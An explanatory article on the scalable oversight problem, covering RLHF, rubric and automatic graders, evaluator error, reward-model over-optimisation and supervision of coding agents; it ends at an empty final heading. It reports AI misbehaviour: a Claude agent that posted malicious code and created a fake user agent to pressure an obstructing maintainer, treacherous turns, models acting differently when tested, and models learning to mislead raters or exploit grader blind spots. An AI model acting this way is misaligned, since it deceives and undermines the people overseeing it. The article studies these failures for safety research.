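# The scalable oversight problem: evaluator error, high-stakes decisions and the limits of average-case performance

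## How AI is trained on human judgement, and the two ways this fails

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system well when good human judgement of its work is scarce, expensive or beyond the evaluator's ability. The evaluator is the person who judges the system's output, or a test or grader used in place of a person. Developers rely on evaluators during training, to make the model more likely to produce outputs that score well, and before release, to decide whether the model is fit to use. Both uses can fail in the same two ways. Evaluators can approve work that is wrong, and a model with a high average score can still fail on one of the few decisions where a single failure does lasting damage.

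A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. This gives it a lot of knowledge but no particular habit of doing what a user asks. It learns that habit in a later stage called post-training, much of which derives from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### Learning a reward from people's choices

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards actions that earned more. This suits a game with a score, but nobody can write a scoring formula for most of what people want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula is likely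 to reward something other than a scrambled egg.

They learned the reward from people instead. A contractor watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, on average in three to five seconds. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict those picks. It gives each clip a number r, and the numbers have to fit the choices through a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

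$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If both clips have the same reward, people should pick each about half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they should pick A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible, while the agent trains to maximise the predicted reward. Contractors keep comparing clips of the agent's latest behaviour, which in these experiments stopped the agent from exploiting flaws in the learned reward.

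The agents learned Atari games and simulated robotics tasks with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback. Nobody had a formula for a backflip, so the method depended on people being able to recognise one. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Collecting more answers averages out random errors, but not errors that most people make in the same direction, which their model of human error does not include.

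Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors did the labelling. They first wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate, which gave a dataset of some 13,000 prompts. Then they ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt, across 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and a reward model learned from the pairs much as in 2017. In the last step the model trained on 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels at all, and the reward model alone scored its answers. Leaving out a term that protects the model's general language skills, it trained to maximise

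$$E_{x,y}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, r is the reward model's score, and E is the average over prompts and answers. The model gives answer y to prompt x with probability π(y | x), and π₀ is the model after the imitation stage. The second term penalizes the model for drifting far from π₀, because a model optimized too strongly for r tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. β sets the size of the penalty.

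Labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they also preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth as many parameters to the full-size GPT-3. They agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The reward model predicted their choices 72% of the time, roughly as well as another labeler would. Neither the 73% nor the 72% measures whether the preferred answer was right. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers.

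### Automatic tests and AI graders

By 2026, much of the reward comes from automatic checks rather than human ratings. *PaperGym* (2026), a paper on training models to write research plans, describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the dominant method for reasoning. In this method, a program checks the model's answer to a maths problem against a known solution, or runs the model's code against tests. Fatigue doesn't affect these checks as it can affect human raters.

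Even when answers are checked automatically, people choose the problems and write the tests. If the tests for a coding task cover five inputs, training rewards any program that handles those five, including one that just stores the five answers in a table. A correct program can also be slow, unreadable or far too long. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) makes the general point that automatic checking makes it easier to tell whether an answer is correct, but doesn't settle what to reward or by how much.

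Many tasks have no known solution to check against, so developers have turned to rubrics for them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a setup in which each prompt comes with a list of criteria, each with a positive or negative weight. A second language model marks every criterion as met or unmet, and the weighted marks combine into one reward. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might add five points if the answer tells the user to call an ambulance and subtract three if it recommends a drug without asking about allergies. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports, including DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's, as signs that such rewards matter in large-scale training.

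A machine can write the rubric itself. *Rubricon* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a small language model on 1,204 health prompts, using machine-written rubrics as the reward. The model outscored a copy trained on rubrics from a rival generator. But the test used rubrics that experts had written for 500 other prompts, so it still depended on human judgement, applied to the grading criteria instead of to individual answers. The same AI grader marked the answers in training and in the test, so any quirk of the grader that the model learned to satisfy would have raised both its training reward and its test score.

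Labelers used to judge each pair of answers. Now a person may exercise that judgement only once, on a test or rubric that is then used to score thousands of answers. This costs far less, but one bad criterion causes errors every time it is used. The AI grader also makes its own errors, and *PaperGym* lists the exploitation of graders' blind spots as one of two main bottlenecks of the rubric approach.

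### Two definitions of scalable oversight

Later papers credit the term "scalable oversight" to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early research agenda whose running example is a robot that cleans offices. The robot's designers want an office that would please the user after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. It should throw out a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray phone. It could learn the difference by asking people whether they have lost anything, but it can't ask all the time.

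Scalable oversight in this sense means getting an AI to behave safely when its designers could evaluate the objective but lack the time to do so often. The natural remedy is to use limited human attention more efficiently. Amodei and colleagues propose training an agent that sees its reward on only some of its attempts (a random 10% in one suggested experiment) but must do well on all of them. The following year's backflip experiments clearly succeeded by that standard.

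Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, cite the 2016 agenda for the term but define a harder problem. They ask how to supervise systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Such a system may know things its supervisors don't, or may be actively trying to mislead them. The paper's example is a language model that has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with a mass of outdated and debunked material. People with no medical training have to get only the sound advice out of it, without consulting a doctor or the literature. In the first experiment, paid participants answered exam-style questions with help from an unreliable chatbot, and the results were encouraging.

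If human attention were unlimited, somebody could inspect every office for hours, which would solve the cleaning-robot problem. The medical problem might well remain, because the supervisors already had enough time. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes nearly the same distinction. It classes mistakes from lack of time, attention or care as tractable, and people's inability to judge difficult tasks as fundamental, because feedback can stay poor "even given perfect information and extended time".

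Researchers have since tended to use the term in its harder sense. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), for instance, describes the problem as how to supervise training accurately on tasks too complex for humans to understand directly. Limited resources are still a problem, however. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan, Google DeepMind assumes for the sake of argument that better methods can settle whether any action of a very powerful model is acceptable, but still expects those methods to take too many resources to apply to every action.

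### Christiano's two difficulties

Both definitions concern the quality and supply of judgement more than cases where one bad action is enough to do the harm. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper and now head of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, has treated these as separate problems since 2015. He favours the basic strategy behind RLHF, in which people, perhaps with help from AI, rate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and training reinforces the highly rated actions. He has also long expected that simple versions of this strategy would face two difficulties, which might make them unworkable.

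One way this fails is that consequences are hard to evaluate. A person who reads a business plan or ten thousand lines of code has to predict its effects, and may approve of something that turns out badly. This worry now applies to present systems as well as future ones. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, lecturing in Toronto in November 2026, described RLHF as a temporary band-aid, because it gives models an incentive to get high scores and does not teach them to help people.

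The other difficulty is sudden betrayal, which the field calls a treacherous turn. A model behaves well while people can correct it, then acts against them once they can't. The harm can happen too fast for anyone to detect or undo, even if every overseer would immediately recognise it as harm. Training is also a poor guide to how likely such a turn is, because a loyal model and one waiting to turn earn the same ratings until then. Tests may not distinguish them either. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems can become aware of being tested, and reports his view that they already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for.

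This second difficulty can arise even when the model has no hidden aims, since such a model can fail just as abruptly as a disloyal one in a situation it has never seen. Google DeepMind's plan warns that limited, expensive oversight will probably prevent harm in the average case but may still miss rare failures, particularly when the model faces conditions unlike those it was trained in.

Even if the first difficulty were solved and every rating in training were correct, the ratings would cover only what the model did in training. Two models could behave identically there even though one of them would do something disastrous in a circumstance that never came up. They would receive identical ratings, so nothing in the training would favour the safe one. A perfect evaluator would rate the disastrous action correctly, but only after the harm was done. Amodei and colleagues considered having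 people check each risky action in advance, for agents that learn by exploring, but noted that there might be too many such actions for human oversight to be practical, or that the actions might come too fast for people to judge.

Conversely, suppose a model never does anything its evaluators would have rejected. If those evaluators approve code with subtle security holes, the model will consistently supply such code. This kind of reliability holds the model to its evaluators' standard but cannot raise that standard.

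Real incidents can involve both failures at once. According to Field, Christiano told the Toronto audience about a Claude agent that posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub during a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. When the project's human maintainer obstructed it, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user of the product to persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable. The agent tried to corrupt the human judgement that served as the safeguard, while its action was already under way in the outside world.

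According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks that better graders and fixes for gamed rewards will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

### Average-case performance, and a coding agent

Both difficulties are easier to place once average-case performance has an exact meaning. Let D be a distribution of inputs, that is, a description of which situations arise and how often. Let ℓ be the loss, the harm or cost that results when the model π responds to an input x. Average-case performance is the expected loss:

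$$L(\pi) = E_{x \sim D}\left[\, \ell(x, \pi(x)) \,\right]$$

A lower L is better. Developers estimate L by scoring the model's responses to a sample of inputs and taking the mean. The RLHF objective has the same form, with reward in place of loss, so training also weights each kind of prompt by how often it appears.

In this notation, when consequences are hard to evaluate, the error is in ℓ, because evaluators record a small loss where the true one is large. With rare failures, ℓ can be right wherever anybody measures it, but the input that matters is too uncommon to appear in the sample or belongs to a situation that D leaves out. As alternatives to the mean, Amodei and colleagues point to earlier work that optimises the worst case or keeps the probability of a very bad result small, though at the time nobody had tested these methods with deep neural networks. The mean is a sensible measure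 when no small set of decisions matters much.

In an invented example, a company runs a coding agent that makes 1,000,000 decisions a year, such as which file to edit, which command to run and whether to merge a change. Nearly all of these decisions are ordinary, and a mistake on one does 1 unit of damage, roughly that of a bug that a colleague has to notice and fix. One decision in 100,000 is critical, and a failure there, such as wiping the customer database and its backups, does 1,000,000 units of damage.

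Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* why agents make such cases pressing. People can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, but an agent may turn the same error into an action that is difficult to reverse. They rank code deployment as a risk with significant but recoverable harm, one tier below irreversible harm. That ranking fits most of what this agent does, except for the critical decisions hidden among its other work.

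The agent's error rates on ordinary and critical decisions are both still unknown, and they need not rise or fall together. Almost all the decisions that the engineers review are ordinary, and a command that will destroy the backups can look much like one that deletes temporary files.

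## Why human evaluators make mistakes

An engineer who approves a command that destroys backups may have looked at it for only ten seconds, may never have worked on that database, or may have been misled by an explanation from the agent that sounded too confident. Researchers have measured all of these causes of error, but seldom separately. Many of the measurements start from how often evaluators agree with one another, which is easier to count.

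### Agreement between evaluators

If two people give opposite verdicts on a question with one right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. Their average error rate on such questions is therefore at least half the rate at which they disagree. InstructGPT's labelers disagreed on about 27% of comparisons, so if every comparison had a right answer, they were wrong at least 13% of the time on average.

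Some agreement is just luck. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), five reviewers judged whether 18 reported software defects were genuine. Pairs of reviewers agreed 61% of the time, but κ was only 0.13, because chance would have produced about 55% agreement. Some of the disagreement was more about which behaviour the specification should preserve than about the facts.

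How much people agree depends heavily on the task. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 chatbot answers, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each turn of a conversation, and all five chose the same label only about 25% of the time. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), human coders could attach several labels to a message, and on average two coders shared only about 52% of the labels that either of them used.

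Evaluators can disagree without any of them being wrong, because some texts support more than one label however carefully they are read. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models disagree with people mostly on texts that people also disagree about, and attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguous texts or instructions.

Developers often resolve disagreement between raters by taking the majority of several ratings. Suppose five raters each get 25% of yes-or-no questions wrong, independently. Their majority is wrong on about 10%. If all five get the same 25% wrong, the majority is still wrong on 25%, and the raters agree on every question. Detecting these shared errors requires comparing the raters' answers with those of someone who knows more or has taken much longer.

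### Too little time and too little expertise

For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected very hard questions from specialists to test leading AI models. Reviewers spent about three to five minutes on each question and didn't have to verify an answer if that would take more than five. In a further check of questions in biology, chemistry and health, reported in a later revision of the paper, experts disputed about 18% of the answers. The figure was 25% under a stricter rule that flagged a question if even one expert dissented.

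The physics questions seem to be worse. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, took the exam's 202 text-only physics questions and picked out 98 on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. Physicists from the relevant subfields then identified the cause of each failure. They attributed 8 to the model and 86 to a defective problem statement or official answer. In the remaining 4, the grader had rejected a correct response.

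At least 43% of the questions are therefore faulty, and the audit checked only those that the model had failed. Removing the faulty questions raised the model's score from 47.3% to 78.7%. Much of this rise was inevitable, because removing failed questions always raises a score, so the count of faulty questions is better evidence than the new score.

A second study of the same exam gives a lower figure, though still a high one for an answer key. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a study of models' reasoning that began with 90 of the physics questions and dropped 11 of them, or 12%, during labelling. Some were ill-posed, and others had more than one defensible answer, such as a question on metal fatigue whose official answer assumes a maximum of ten million load cycles, when one million is an equally standard choice. People studying something else probably notice fewer faults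 than physicists who are looking for them. However, the physicists could see the model's response, which may have inclined some of them towards it.

Short reviews can't explain every mistake. Specialists wrote CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, yet Ansari and colleagues' auditors had to repair 29 of them and discard one more. Typical repairs added a missing boundary condition or spelled out a convention. The person who writes a problem already knows which convention applies, so they can easily overlook that the problem doesn't state it.

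Some mistakes also recur across answer keys. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports many keys that treat depreciation or percentage growth as linear, when both compound. A model that calculated correctly would lose marks on every such question. Using a statistical screen for suspicious questions, an expert found 16 invalid ones that an earlier round of corrections had missed.

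Automatic graders also make errors. One problem in PHYBench, another physics benchmark, asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the grader gave it zero because the answer key wrote the same quantity as √6P/18. On the three benchmarks that drew their problems from public sources, Ansari and colleagues' auditors attributed only 4 of the 152 failures they examined to the model.

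Most ratings come from people with much less training than these physicists. *BenchMarker* (2026) cites a finding that crowdworkers disagree with experts 25% of the time about the quality of multiple-choice questions. Replacing crowdworkers with experts helps less on some criteria than on others. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts rated 60 emotional-support replies from AI systems. Their agreement (κ) was 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user but only 0.40 on how far it endorsed them. With so few replies, the true value for endorsement could be from about 0.04 to 0.64.

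### Confident, long and agreeable answers

Evaluators with enough time and knowledge can still respond to the wrong features of an answer. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured the effect of tone. The models used in the study are obsolete, but the finding is about the human raters.

Researchers gave each model hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers then judged 1,500 outputs, with separate groups scoring overall quality, marking errors and rating assertiveness. The researchers themselves carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error. Compared with that check, the crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, though the researchers had found fewer.

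Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality, which could arise because people reward confidence or because better answers tend to be more confident. The comparison with the researchers' check is stronger evidence because it concerns errors in the same texts, although Hosking and colleagues concede that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased.

In a related experiment, the researchers found that effort matters too. Raters agreed closely on whether a model had refused a request (0.94 on a scale similar to κ) and much less on whether it had made a factual error (0.64). Refusals also had the largest effect on the overall quality score, while factual errors had a much smaller one. Checking a claim takes more work than spotting a refusal. A rater's first impression of a response also seems to affect how they judge its other qualities. Raters marked a response as less factual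 when it belonged to a different prompt, even though they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the prompt.

Long answers can have a similar advantage. Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answer to a human's 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. That study attributed the preference to a wordy, chatty style.

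Flattery can also mislead evaluators. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes research in which AI models took the user's side more often than human judges of the same situations did, and users preferred and trusted the more flattering models. Training can increase evaluators' errors too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people with three minutes per question made more mistakes in judging a model's answers after the model had been trained with RLHF than before.

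### When there is too much to check

A better-qualified person who spent longer on any single item would avoid many of these errors. Most discussions of scalable oversight concern its harder sense, but Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, thinks a more central case is an AI that takes too many actions for people to study each one closely. Given enough time, people could understand any one of these actions well enough to judge how good it was, even if they didn't know what the best action would have been.

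Suppose an agent submits a change to a company's code. To judge whether the change adds a security hole, a reviewer may have to learn that part of the code, read the tests the agent wrote and review the steps it took, which might take an afternoon. The coding agent in the earlier example makes 1,000,000 decisions a year. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, or about 46 people working full time. If the company employs ten reviewers, they have about 65 seconds for each decision.

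This budget per action determines how subtle a problem the reviewers can catch. On Shlegeris's view, the main use of oversight techniques is to get the same quality of review with less human time. Even with enough budget, reviewers may be unable to produce enough judgements (a throughput problem), or each judgement may arrive too late (a delay problem). Hiring more people helps with throughput but doesn't make each review faster, and an agent that has to wait for approval sits idle. Delay also hurts any training method that updates the model continuously from fresh ratings.

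Companies can save time by reviewing only some of the work, if they know which cases to pick. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on audits of patient records. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence level, and the hospital would have to decide which verdicts to accept and which to send to a clinician. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet a 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Over 10,000 audits, GPT-5.4 would require 960 more reviews than Sonnet 5, despite being slightly more accurate alone.

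Shlegeris's distinction stops mattering when an action is so subtle that checking it would cost more than the whole AI project, even if people could understand it in principle. Shlegeris doubts that the first transformative models will take such subtle actions, because they may not be much smarter than people. The argument also assumes that evaluators will understand an action if they have enough time, but they won't if they share a misconception or if the evidence doesn't exist yet.

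The physics audit fits the quantity argument well. Specialists with enough time could say who was at fault in each disputed case, but Ansari and colleagues covered only 56 of the 70 problems in CritPt, the most advanced benchmark they audited, because they ran short of people and expertise.

### What changes when people supervise agents

A person rating a chatbot's answer judges one text. A person supervising an agent also has to follow its plan, its reasoning, the tools it picks and its exchanges with other programs, all of which appear faster than anyone can properly read them. In practice, the agent periodically stops to ask for permission. Mitchell and colleagues describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users keep approving requests but stop paying attention to them.

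According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a person can catch an AI system's errors only if the errors are detectable, the person is capable of spotting them, and there is an effective way to intervene. Making someone responsible when these conditions aren't met, as may be the case for an engineer with 65 seconds per decision, creates only an illusion of control.

Mitchell and colleagues add that overseeing AI systems can erode the skills it requires. They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial automation. Bainbridge's "irony of automation" is that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Developers who supervise coding agents report becoming less familiar with the code they have to review and finding even simple problems harder to fix. Newcomers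 may never acquire the skills at all. If AI developers treat a tired user's approvals as a sign of success, they may train the next model to elicit more such approvals.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Decades of research on aviation and industrial automation support the claim that attention fades. For the claim that people who use AI agents lose skills, Mitchell and colleagues rely more on self-reports and on studies of related activities, including one that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan that is already under way. That difference is real, but it doesn't show how far people can adapt.

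Mitchell and colleagues suggest that companies plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the supervisor catches. They also suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, as they acknowledge, and managers could misuse the results.

A human supervisor can also make the outcome worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that compared people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone (both figures are Hedges' g).

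The result depended on who was better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person reduced performance (g = −0.54). One team ran the same experiment on several tasks, with these results for two of them:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
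| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. In over 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, which many rules on human oversight require. Showing people the AI's confidence or explanations made no significant difference.

These experiments mostly predate agents, and their results varied widely. They also measure average performance, but a supervisor who slightly lowers an agent's accuracy on ordinary decisions could still be worth having if they stop the agent from wiping a database.

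*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 106 experiments and finds tentative signs that people work better with an AI when they learn afterwards whether each decision was right. AI explanations were associated with gains when people got this feedback and with losses when they didn't. This is only partly good news for scalable oversight, because the hardest tasks to supervise are often those where nobody can tell people afterwards whether they were right.

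### Whether checking is easier than producing

RLHF relies on people recognising good work that they couldn't have produced, as they did when they judged a simulated robot's backflips. People can clearly do this for some problems. For example, a computer can take years to find the two large prime factors of a number, but anyone with a computer can check the answer in an instant by multiplying them.

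Computer-checked proofs are the best case for evaluators. Finding a proof may take months, but once somebody has written it in a formal language such as Lean, a program checks every step, and a confident tone doesn't affect the result. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they had in mind, which usually means reading some definitions, and these are far shorter than the proof.

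It's easy to test whether a program has sorted a list, but much harder to establish that a program has no security holes. One successful attack proves that a hole exists, but a reviewer can only rule out holes by considering everything an attacker might try. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites evidence that people miss vulnerabilities introduced by AI coding assistants. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers who supervise agents also tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

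Checking an answer in advanced physics can take as much work as finding it. Ansari and colleagues did not have access to CritPt's official solutions, so their auditors had to derive the answers themselves before they could grade the models' answers.

Research judgement is harder to check because no test settles whether an experiment was worth running or whether an argument has overlooked something. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI-generated safety research may contain errors unlike those humans make and arguments that people can't evaluate. It classes such work as a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task.

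Work with long-term consequences can be harder to evaluate than to produce. A model can easily write a ten-year business plan, but the facts that would show whether the plan is good don't exist yet. Evaluators could judge it easily after ten years, but that would be too late to help train the model that wrote it.

### Has the problem arrived?

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought that the hard version of the problem had not yet arrived. He argued that people could still understand what current models were doing by reviewing it directly. An AI assistant was sometimes useful for reviewing long transcripts, he said, but only because the model was "doing a lot of stuff". Shlegeris holds a similar view.

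Hubinger expects this to change. As long as people can read a transcript and tell whether something is wrong, they can fix the problem and test the model again. Once a system is too smart for them to follow, they can't reliably tell whether something is wrong or whether a fix worked. Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 backflip paper, takes a similar view in *Alignment is not solved*. Leike writes that much present safety work depends on people still being able to read and understand what models produce. Without that understanding, improving a model would be like raising its score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

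Mitchell and colleagues think oversight is already failing. Much of their disagreement with Hubinger comes from considering different evaluators. Hubinger has in mind a researcher who can spend as long as necessary on a transcript, while Mitchell and colleagues describe a worker who has already approved dozens of requests that day. The worker's oversight can fail even though the researcher's would succeed.

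Models have improved since Hubinger wrote, but the physics audit of September 2026 gives the view some support. When GPT-5.6 Sol was right and the official answer was wrong, specialists could still tell. However, those questions had definite answers. Leike reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though the team devoted much of its 2025 scalable oversight research to them.

Planted errors would help detect the failure Mitchell and colleagues describe, because a tired supervisor misses mistakes that an alert one would catch. They would be much less useful for detecting the one Hubinger expects, since people can plant only the kinds of error they already know how to recognise.

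## How training turns evaluators' mistakes into model behaviour

One wrong rating among thousands barely changes a model. Errors matter when they form a pattern, because training reinforces whatever earns high ratings, including behaviour that evaluators rated highly by mistake. The damage depends on whether the errors are mostly in the same direction and how strongly training optimises for high ratings.

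### Random and systematic error

Suppose a careful rater would pick answer A over answer B with probability q. Real raters slip with probability p and give the opposite choice, whatever the answers are. A then wins with probability

$$q' = (1-p)\,q + p\,(1-q)$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$q' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2p)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If careful raters would pick A 80% of the time, its margin over an even split is 30 points. If each judgement is flipped with probability p = 0.25, A wins 65% of the time and the margin falls to 15 points. The preference looks half as strong, but it still favours A, as it will for any p below one half.

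The uncertainty in a measured percentage shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a margin half as large with the same confidence takes four times as many labels. If each label is wrong with probability p, training needs about 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many labels as it would without errors. The 2017 backflip experiments assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those answers are right by luck, so p is 0.05 and training needs only 23% more labels, compared with a hundred times as many at p = 0.45.

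More labels don't correct a systematic error. Suppose raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one 60% of the time. After 100 comparisons, the standard error is about 5 points, so the preference could still be a fluke. After 10,000 it is about half a point, and the developers can be sure that their raters prefer the wrong answer. A reward model that fits these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula gives the wrong answer 0.4 more reward than the correct one, and further data only make that figure more precise.

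Random slips can also add up to a systematic error if raters make them more often about some qualities than others. Refusals, for instance, are easier to spot than factual errors. Suppose careful raters would penalise both faults equally, but real raters always notice a refusal and reverse 40% of the choices that depend on a factual error. The margin against factual errors then shrinks to a fifth of what it should be. As a result, a model that doesn't know the answer gets more reward by guessing than by declining to answer, even though nobody involved prefers false answers.

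### Choosing the highest-rated answer

A simple way to use a reward model is to generate several answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are wrong in a way that evaluators rate above every correct answer, and the other 90% are correct. The chosen answer is wrong whenever at least one of the n candidates is of the overrated kind:

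$$P(\text{wrong}) = 1 - 0.9^n$$

If correct answers get a rating of 7 and the overrated ones get 8, the results are:

| Candidates (n) | Chosen answer is wrong | Average rating of chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7.10 |
| 4 | 34% | 7.34 |
| 16 | 81% | 7.81 |
| 64 | 99.9% | 8.00 |

The ratings improve at every step while the answers get worse. An audit before selection would have found that evaluators rated about nine in ten answers correctly, but that accuracy held only for the answers the model produced at the time. Selection replaced those answers with ones that evaluators misjudge. Evaluators would give the same high ratings in a second round, whereas if the high ratings had come from random slips, a second round would have exposed many of them.

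Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. The RLHF objective given earlier, with its penalty for drifting from the original model π₀, has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A lead of 1 in reward therefore multiplies an overrated answer's odds by e^(1/β). If overrated answers start at 10% of the output, they rise to 23% at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.5 and 94% at β = 0.2. A larger penalty limits the damage, but it also limits how much the model can improve in the ways its developers wanted. Both calculations hold even if the model doesn't know that its answers are wrong and has no aims.

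### Over-optimised reward models

Real reward models have many errors of different sizes, so the decline is less tidy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes experiments that traced it. Measuring true human preferences throughout training would have taken an enormous number of labels, so the researchers used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised language models against the learned scores, using reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. The gold model's score showed whether the answers had really improved.

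They improved at first and then got worse. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where d measures how far the trained model has moved from the original one. More exactly, d is the square root of the KL divergence, which is the average of the same log-ratio that appears in the RLHF penalty. The constants a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. Setting the slope of this curve to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). The score returns to its starting level at d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times as far out. A developer who keeps training past that point ends up with a model that is worse than the original by the gold standard, though the learned reward may still be rising.

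The effect of extra data was harder to determine than that of a larger reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments varied the number of comparisons but did not yield an explicit law for its effect.

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs, but this doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts on the answers replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length, which such training often exploits, did not reduce the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

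Using a gold model made these experiments affordable, but it also made the gold score correct by definition. The experiments therefore measure how far a reward model's scores can diverge from its raters' judgements. Developers can correct that divergence by asking the raters about the latest answers from the model being trained, as the backflip experiments did. If the raters themselves overrate an answer, asking them again repeats the error.

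### Training that makes people worse judges

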